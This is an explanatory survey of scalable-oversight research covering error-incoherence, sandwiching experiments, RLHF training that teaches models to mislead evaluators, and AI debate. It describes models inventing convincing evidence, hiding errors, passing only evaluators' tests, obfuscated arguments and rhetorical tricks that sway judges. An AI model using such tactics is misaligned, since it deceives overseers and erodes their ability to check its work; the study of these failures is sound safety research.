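Suppose a robot is meant to stop at a desk. If it always stops 2 metres too far east, all its error is bias. If it stops 2 metres east half the time and 2 metres west the other half, its average position is correct and all its error is variance. If it stops 3 metres east half the time and 1 metre west the other half, its average position is 1 metre east. The squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, so 80% of the error is random. Hägele and colleagues call this percentage the error-incoherence.

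The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was random. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

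The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed about the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step optimisation procedure. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target before they could follow it reliably. The study dates from summer 2025 and does not cover the much stronger language models released since.

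If most failures are random, an overseer could know a model's objective and still be unable to explain a particular failure. The agent that renamed itself Alex Turner and then waited for 81 turns may have had no goal in waiting. Its "objective" would then describe what it does on average over many runs, and one bad run would be weak evidence about that objective.

Critics doubt that the measure supports such broad conclusions. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the writer RobertM points out that it does not measure how large the errors are. A highly capable model whose few errors are scattered counts as very incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. He also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones.

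One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the link with model size was complex but the link with task length was "extremely robust". In another comment, the team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word and that they had not studied whether the errors within a single run are related. This is a serious gap for an overseer, because ten runs could each pursue a different wrong goal from start to finish, and the measure would count their errors as mostly random.

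Others question what causes the link with length. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long chains of reasoning can make more answers seem plausible than short chains can, so the pattern may come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that many long runs fail because the model loses track of information from early in the run. The post proposes a test, but reports no results: if the prediction is right, repeating that information just before the critical decision should prevent the failure.

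The method also needs a known correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues say that this limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives. In the comments, the author argued that deception would show up as bias, because a deceptive model would consistently produce an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true only if the model misbehaves often. If the delivery robot goes to a locked storeroom instead of the desk in one run out of every hundred, scoring those runs as 1 and the rest as 0 gives a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0099, so 99% of the error counts as random. The figure would be the same whether the robot had lost its way or had a goal in the storeroom, so the overseer would have to look at what it did there to tell the difference.

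## When the agent knows more than the overseer: sandwiching experiments

Suppose the delivery robot also chooses which medicine to carry, by reading a patient's symptoms and taking a bottle from a cabinet. An office worker who watches the whole run still can't tell whether the robot took the right bottle.

This expertise gap is hard to study because researchers need to know the right answers to measure how often overseers are wrong, and the gap matters most when nobody knows them. Sandwiching experiments avoid this problem by choosing overseers who know less than other people who are available to check the answers.

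### How a sandwiching experiment works

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching after considering GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about illness that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on a web forum, but by default it imitated them. Cotra asked how people who know less than a model could get its best advice and tell that they had got it.

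In the medicine example, the non-experts are office workers who want the patient to get the right bottle but can't reliably choose it. The robot chooses correctly more often than they do, and pharmacists do better than the robot. The workers try to get reliable choices out of the robot without the pharmacists' help. They might question it about each bottle, ask another model to explain the medical terms, or split the problem into parts for different people to check. When the workers are satisfied, the pharmacists mark the results. The researchers then change the method and repeat the experiment until they know whether any version works and how badly it can fail.

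In the comments on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one reader insisted that no data from the experts should be used in training, and Cotra agreed. If the method relied on pharmacists' knowledge, for example, its success would tell us little about cases where there are no such experts to ask.

A simple way to score a method is by the share of the gap it closes:

share closed = (non-experts with the method − baseline) ÷ (experts − baseline)

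Suppose the workers choose correctly 50% of the time alone, the robot 70%, the pharmacists 95%, and the workers using the robot 80%. The method closes 40% (10/25) of the gap to the pharmacists' accuracy if the baseline is the robot's accuracy, and 67% (30/45) if the baseline is the workers' accuracy. But workers who accepted every bottle the robot chose would close 44% of the gap by the second measure without overseeing anything, so the robot's accuracy is the better baseline.

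This design lets researchers use present models to study a future problem. The workers can't consult the pharmacists, so their position is much like the one everyone would be in with a system that knows more than any human. But the researchers have the pharmacists' answers, so they can discover that a method fails before anyone relies on it. Cotra suggested similar experiments in which people who can't program supervise a model that writes code, or people who speak only English supervise one that translates.

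Sandwiching can't test oversight of a model that knows more than every expert, because nobody could mark the model's answers. Cotra expects that methods which work in several subjects, and for people at several levels of expertise, have a good chance of still working once models overtake the best people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less confident. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they warn that methods tested on weaker-than-human models may not carry over to stronger ones, partly because stronger models may use arguments that people can't follow. They still recommend tasks that experts find easy to check and non-experts find hard to check, since these are among the few where researchers can measure whether a method helps.

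### The first test

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022, in a simplified form. Participants could chat with a language model but not retrain it, and the researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, from school to professional level. The other answered questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

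| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, combined by vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Measured from the model's best score, individual participants closed 40% of the gap on exam questions and 37% on stories. These results come from only four people per task. Each group started with five, but the researchers excluded one person from each who had scored far above the model without help (84% and 89%). Those two didn't fit the design, which requires non-experts who know less than the model. Excluding them also made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless.

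With the model's help, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on exam questions and from 38% to 75% on stories. These averages are close to the participants' accuracy, so people were not badly overconfident overall. But they were too confident in the answers they felt surest about. Combining their votes gave 99% confidence in the answers to 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. On the stories, it gave 99% confidence in 89 answers, of which 88% were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them. The researchers concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

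Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Overseers of a model that knows more than anyone would have to decide without that feedback when a method was reliable enough to use.

### Judging the model or deferring to it

Later work casts doubt on how much the participants were overseeing the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested that some of the improvement on exam questions could be explained more simply, by people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't.

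A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Each exam question had four options, so someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If that person instead accepted the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

This is almost exactly what participants scored with the model's help. The match doesn't prove that they used this strategy, and the model was probably less accurate on the questions they found hard. But it shows that a large improvement is possible even if nobody can tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, below the 77% participants scored. They often asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it, which is closer to real checking.

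The strategy of deferring to the model when unsure becomes less useful as language models improve, and they have improved greatly since 2022. If the model were right 95% of the time, the person in this example could raise that to 97% at most. The gain would be smaller if the model's mistakes were on questions the person couldn't answer either.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

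In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. Their accuracy rose from 55% before they chatted with the model to 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the answer it gave when asked directly. The model had got one of each participant's four questions wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (37%) answered that question correctly. The overall score implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Because the model had three times as many correct answers as mistakes, they lost more by rejecting correct answers than they gained by correcting mistakes.

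Some participants did question the model effectively. In 40 of the 72 successes, they caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

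Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate. They did better than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy of 73% was not significantly different from the others' 69%.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list, written by the model, of things to check. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten other people who researched the questions without AI also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

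People became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This included people who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and verifying each one can make the conclusion seem more reliable. More effort therefore doesn't guarantee better oversight if people see the model's answer first.

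### When training rewards approval

The models in these experiments made mistakes, but nobody had trained them to make those mistakes hard for the participants to notice. Ordinary training can have that effect, because reinforcement learning from human feedback gives a wrong answer that looks right the same reward as a correct one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with real evaluators. For a reading task, they trained a small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They did this twice, first with a scoring system that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and then with one that imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models' answers.

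For a programming task, the researchers had too few human judgements to build a scoring system. A pilot study showed that evaluators mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a second model for passing the two easiest tests of each program.

Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated answers for the reading task, with three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Training raised their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

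| | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgements wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The evaluators were as careful with the trained model's work as with the untrained model's. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. On one problem, this made the worse program look better. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test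 but passed 58% of the full set.

When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, its accuracy improved and its mistakes misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the main cause, not training itself. The models were small by current standards, and the programming result is based on ten students, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models or evaluators. Experts with unlimited time would probably have caught more errors, but they would be too expensive to rate answers on the scale that training requires.

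Approval is also poor evidence about what a model is pursuing. Suppose one agent aims to be correct and another aims to win approval. The first is right 60% of the time, and evaluators approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so its approval rate is 64%. The second is right only 55% of the time, but evaluators approve 65% of its wrong answers and the same 80% of its right ones, so its approval rate is 73%. Each approval is therefore weak evidence that the agent aims for approval, and a long run of approvals is stronger evidence. An overseer who takes such a run as a sign that the agent wants to be correct is drawing the wrong conclusion.

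Lang and colleagues' software-installing agent learned to hide errors from evaluators who saw only part of a run. Wen's evaluators could see the whole answer but lacked the time or skill to judge it. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same problem in AI-written research, because training on reviewers' approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

### Simpler decisions for non-experts and specialists

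Another approach is to give people decisions they can make. The commenter on Cotra's proposal compared a non-expert and a model to a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but not how to put it into legal terms, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. The commenter doubts that people have found a good solution in centuries of trying.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried to solve a similar problem for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. Their system splits the specification into a tree of small topics. For each topic, it asks the user to choose or rank a few options, or to answer "don't know" or "don't care". It uses the answers to update the remaining questions. Once all topics are finished, a model writes the specification.

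The researchers tested the system on 37 websites. The users were simulated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which had the intended specification in its instructions. A further model scored the share of the intended requirements that appeared in the result:

| Model writing the specification | Programming tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
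| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree gave the best score with all three models, but the size of the improvement varied a lot. The 54% increase that Zhou and colleagues emphasise is for Gemini, compared with ordinary conversation. The improvement over Claude's programming tool was less than 4%. The simulated users also knew exactly what they wanted, whereas real people often discover it along the way. Only one real non-expert took part, on ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions.

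The system instead addresses the expertise gap by helping the model learn the user's goal. The options offered can also show the user that the model has misunderstood, for example if every option for a village bakery's website assumes the bakery is an international chain. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system may build on an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong objective.

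Overseers can also ask specialists only for judgements they are able to make. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements. Each possible answer has its own specialist. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the answer in that specialist's field is correct.

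Suppose there are four options and a specialist rules one out. A model that knows the right answer never picks the excluded option. A model that is wrong picks it a third of the time, because it is one of three wrong options and the researchers chose it at random. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the excluded option, and K is the number of options, then its accuracy is

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

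If the model avoids the excluded option 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%, even though nobody has identified the right answer to any of those questions.

Each judgement gives less information than a known right answer, so the estimate needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many questions to be equally precise. At an accuracy of 70%, that is about four times as many with four options and twelve times as many with ten. Mistakes by the specialists also matter more, since an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimate by three percentage points with four options and nine with ten.

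Yin and colleagues applied the method to existing benchmarks for language models, including tests in finance and medicine. The method can estimate how often a model is right when no single person could mark its answers, but it can't show which answers are right. It works only if the correct answer is on the list and some specialist would recognise it, so it doesn't cover a model that knows more than all the specialists put together.

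### When no human expert is better than the machine

Cotra suggested ways to check a model that has surpassed every expert. Researchers could give experts and ordinary people the same assistance and see whether both groups train similar models. If the assistance works, differences in expertise should have little effect, although the models could also be similar because both groups share a mistake. Researchers could also wait until the answer is known, for example by comparing a forecast with later share prices. Bowkis and colleagues propose a related test that uses research completed after a model's training data ends.

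Cotra also suggested building tools that let professional Go players learn from AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did something similar with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns of internal activity that led to particular plans. They kept only those that contained information missing from human games and that helped another AI system choose its moves. Then they found chess positions that illustrated each remaining pattern.

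In one position, most players would attack with a rook on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead makes a quiet queen move to regroup its pieces on the other side. Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in such positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then took a second test. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

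People at the top of their field can therefore learn something from a system that is better than they are. But the researchers selected ideas that were teachable, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The four participants were among the best players in the world, and an office worker would probably have learned much less. The method also needs access to the network's internal activity, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

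Chess also makes the problem of objectives unusually easy, because everyone knew that AlphaZero was trying to win, or at least draw. The grandmasters learned about its plans and intermediate goals, such as moving the pieces to a better part of the board, but they didn't have to find out what its final goal was.

### What correct answers reveal about goals

Most of these experiments measured whether people reached the right answer, and the website study measured whether the result matched what the user wanted. None of them required people to identify an unknown objective.

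Bowman's participants noticed that the model readily accepted corrections, which helped when they had found a real mistake, but that it also went along with their misunderstandings. An assistant that aims to be accurate and one that aims to agree behave the same way whenever the user is right. The user can tell them apart only by being wrong and later finding out, which is least likely to happen in subjects the user knows little about. The expertise gap therefore hides evidence about the model's goal as well as mistakes in its answers.

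Even a pharmacist would have this difficulty if the robot chose the same bottles under two different aims, for example curing patients and passing inspections. Cotra was very uncertain whether work like hers would help with a model that behaves well in training only because it knows it is being trained.

Prior beliefs may make this worse. Recchia and colleagues suggest that someone deciding whether to believe a capable model's claim that it shares human goals may already be inclined to, because the model is so often right about other things. They didn't test this, but their participants did become more confident in false answers from a model that was usually right.

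Tools that examine a model's internal activity don't yet fill the gap reliably. One detector had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when the input contained a hidden trigger. Wen and colleagues tried the detector on their own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, and it did little better than guessing.

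Wen's experiment could be adapted to test people's knowledge of goals directly. The researchers trained one model to win approval and another to be correct. Participants could study a set of answers from each model and say which was which, where guessing would score 50%. Comparing novices, students and professional programmers would show how much the expertise gap affects people's ability to identify a goal. The same participants could also mark the answers as right or wrong, which would show whether people who are good at identifying goals are also good at spotting errors.

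## Judging a debate between systems that know more

Debate is meant to reduce a question that overseers can't answer to one they can. A second AI system looks for a mistake in the first one's answer, the first one replies, and they continue until they disagree about something small enough for a person to check. For example, an office worker who can't tell whether a robot brought the right medicine can still read the date on the bottle.

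In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, the two systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit, before the judge picks a winner. Training rewards each system only for winning. Neither has to defend a particular answer, and both may give the same one. After training, users can take the answer without holding the debate.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters answering a question about where to go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali. Bali is ahead because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full answer would compare every destination and consider every objection to each. The debate follows one line of argument, and the judge has to settle only the last point. If the first debater switches to Hawaii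 halfway through, it loses because it has given up on Alaska.

### Checking one shelf instead of a thousand

The same narrowing can settle a question that would take a person days to check. Suppose the question is how many out-of-date bottles are on the 1,024 shelves of a pharmacy's storeroom. Debater A says 37, and debater B says that's too many. A then has to split its total between the two halves of the room, for example 20 in the west half and 17 in the east half. B objects to the figure for the west half, so A splits the 20 between two quarters of the room, and so on. After ten splits, only one shelf is left. A says it holds one out-of-date bottle, B says it holds none, and the judge checks the shelf.

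The judge has added ten pairs of small numbers and checked one shelf. If A's total is wrong, A's count for at least one of the two halves must be wrong, so B always has something to object to. If the total is right, A can give correct counts at every split, and B's objections lead to a shelf that proves B wrong. A room with a million shelves would need only 20 splits. Irving and colleagues use this method to count the prime numbers below a very large number, and the judge checks a single number at the end.

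Debaters can also locate a mistake in a long run by repeatedly halving it. A says where the robot will be after 1,024 moves and after 512, B says which half contains the mistake, and ten rounds later they disagree about one move. This works only if the environment has no randomness. If the floor randomly reverses one move in three, a dishonest debater could describe a run in which it reversed twenty moves in a row. The judge would find nothing wrong with any single move, even though the probability of twenty reversals in a row is about one in 3.5 billion. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. Brown-Cohen and Irving, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), later designed debates that can also handle AI systems whose behaviour is partly random.

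### What the theory guarantees

Computer scientists call time polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, such as its square. A judge limited to polynomial time and working alone can answer relatively easy questions. If one AI system supplies answers, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a large sudoku.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate between two perfect players lets the same judge reach the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limit on its length. A novice can't tell whether a move is good, but can count the score after two perfect players have finished the game.

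The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misapplies the rules. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough for honesty to be the winning strategy.

A later result concerns how much of a debate the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which debater A writes out every step of a computation. Debater B either accepts it or names one step as wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step B has named. Three more bits give A's result for that step and the two values that went into it. For a computation of s steps, the judge therefore reads

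log₂(s) + 3 bits

Researchers have proved that for every problem debate can solve efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input size. No method can use fewer bits than that logarithm if the answer depends on the whole input. For an input of a million bits, they give a figure of about 20 bits, which is right for a computation with roughly as many steps as the input has bits. If the number of steps is the square of the number of input bits, the formula gives 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

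Only the judge saves time, because debater A still has to write out the whole computation and B has to find the error in it. The proof again assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if that power were limited.

### Flaws that neither side can find

B can name the wrong step only if it knows which step is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They had found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement, so that its opponent can later ask the copy what an ambiguous word meant. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that contain a flaw, though neither debater knows where.

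They illustrate the problem with a number so large that nobody can find its factors. An honest debater can run a quick test that proves the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, arguing that there are no factors below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range in two for as long as the debate lasts.

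A judge might see through this trick, because the honest debater can explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The physics arguments contained no such clue. Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build an argument of that kind. It picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then defends that claim the same way, and repeats this many times. By the end it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

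Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right. The judge thinks there is a 50% chance that one step is wrong, then checks ten steps at random and finds no mistake. The chance that the argument is flawed falls only to 49.7%. The honest debater can't help the judge, because all it can truthfully say is that each step is very probably correct. A dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument of the same length.

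Random checks do work if the argument is short, or if it would take many flaws to overturn the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like these. An expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of something after long experience with similar cases, but be unable to break that experience into steps a layperson could check. Debate was supposed to help with this sort of expertise gap.

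### Estimating where a flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2024 debate protocols avoid the problem by requiring the debater to write out its full argument in a form that people could check. For a computer program, this would mean documentation that explains every line and answers every plausible objection in advance.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep debates short by giving the two systems different jobs. The prover states an answer and splits it into supporting claims. The estimator gives a probability for each claim and never has to say which one is wrong. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and splits that claim in turn. The prover earns a reward only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and a bigger error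 earns more. In the last round, the estimator's probability is compared with a person's judgement.

Suppose the prover supports a false answer with ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, so the estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points and the prover's reward will be small. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains little from arguments whose flaws it can't locate.

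An honest prover can win because the available reward grows each round. If the estimator keeps giving a true claim too low a probability, it must eventually contradict either its own earlier estimates or the person's judgement. The prover then earns more than it has lost so far.

The proof shows that an estimator can compete with the prover without using much more computing power, but only if the prover makes few claims per round. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q claims, which is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

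An honest prover's success also depends on two assumptions. It must be able to answer every question that its own argument raises, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the supporting claims never add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, a stable argument satisfies

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

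for some small number ρ. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000.

Stability also affects how many debates it takes before training gets a useful signal. That number grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, it is about 32 if ρ is 2 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

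If the only argument for a true answer is unstable, the prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, and rejecting both is safer. They suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for the rest. Their guarantee also holds only on average, so a judge can still be wrong about a particular question. In the July 2026 version of the paper, they corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

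Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but she wrote in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The method also needs people to judge the final claims well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes good human input among the assumptions that a safety argument based on debate would have to make.

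### Experiments with a hidden text

The first experiment used an image classifier as the judge. Irving and colleagues showed a handwritten digit to two debaters, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Each debater revealed three pixels to the classifier, which couldn't see the rest. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six chosen by the debaters. For the 88.9% result, the dishonest debater had to name its digit in advance. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when it could change its answer during the debate.

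In early tests, Parrish and colleagues (2022) studied whether debate helps people answer difficult questions about long passages. They reported the discouraging results in the titles of two papers: *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*.

Debate did better when only the debaters could read the whole text and they could quote from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is right half the time. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared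 with 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate. When the judges were language models weaker than the debaters, the figures were 76% and 48%.

These are large gains, but the judges in these experiments lacked information rather than expertise. They could understand the text once a debater quoted the right sentence. A debater can similarly help an overseer who hasn't seen the robot's camera footage by showing the right ten seconds, but an overseer who has seen everything and doesn't know enough pharmacy needs a different kind of help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debates without a hidden text, and the judges, all language models, didn't consistently do better than when they answered alone.

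### Changing people's minds without a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept a false statement about American policy on them in the 1970s.

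| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement on the same question was statistically significant (p = 0.028). But the judges started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so about half of the gain only brought them up to that level. The percentages fit 38 correct answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed after reading the debate, their score would have been at least this far from 50% about one time in six.

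Two more groups read debates and answered again before discussing them with others, scoring 63.0% and 54.3%. Together, the three groups were right about 59% of the time, which guessing would rarely produce. Debate therefore probably left people somewhat more accurate than chance.

The comparison with consultancy is less clear than the headline suggests, because the nine-point difference in final scores could be chance in groups of this size. There is also little evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions, where the score of 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues argue that it does carry over, since the score was almost the same on the original question. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so the result fits full transfer and no transfer equally well.

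Combining several judges' answers improved accuracy more than having the judges talk to each other. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8%, while group discussion left accuracy almost unchanged. Confidence was also a useful sign of accuracy. Of the judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, but they made up little more than a quarter of all judges.

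The same debates had mixed effects on language models acting as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. A company that replaced human judges with weaker models to save money couldn't assume that the human results would apply.

### Winning by style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win through presentation. The researchers had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In some debates, one side repeated early information to anchor the judge's opinion, used fallacies, added jargon, or wrote at greater length. These rhetorical devices were given equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants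 read one debate without having read the story, then decided who was guilty.

The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and moved none the other way. The result therefore estimates the effect of devices that had already swayed a language model, not of jargon or long speeches in general. A debater that trains against a judge would select its tactics in much the same way, although the researchers told the debaters in this study to use the devices.

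Noticing a device may offer some protection. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were only 30% of those who saw a device. People who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other explanations. Neither comparison was randomised, so both differences may reflect how carefully people read.

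Speaking order appeared to have a bigger effect than any device. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and each always had the same speaking order, so part of this difference may come from the stories themselves. The two figures imply that overall accuracy was only a little above 50%, even though both debaters had to stick to the facts of the story.

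Results like these fall far short of what high-stakes oversight would need. In her comments on the prover-estimator work, Barnes argued for experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. These experiments would test whether the judges reach the correct answer very reliably, which is much harder than beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

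A debater's objection is useful only if it is better than what the judge could have worked out alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined this using language models in every role. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. In the debates, another copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model, with nothing hidden from it, then judged whether the solution was correct.

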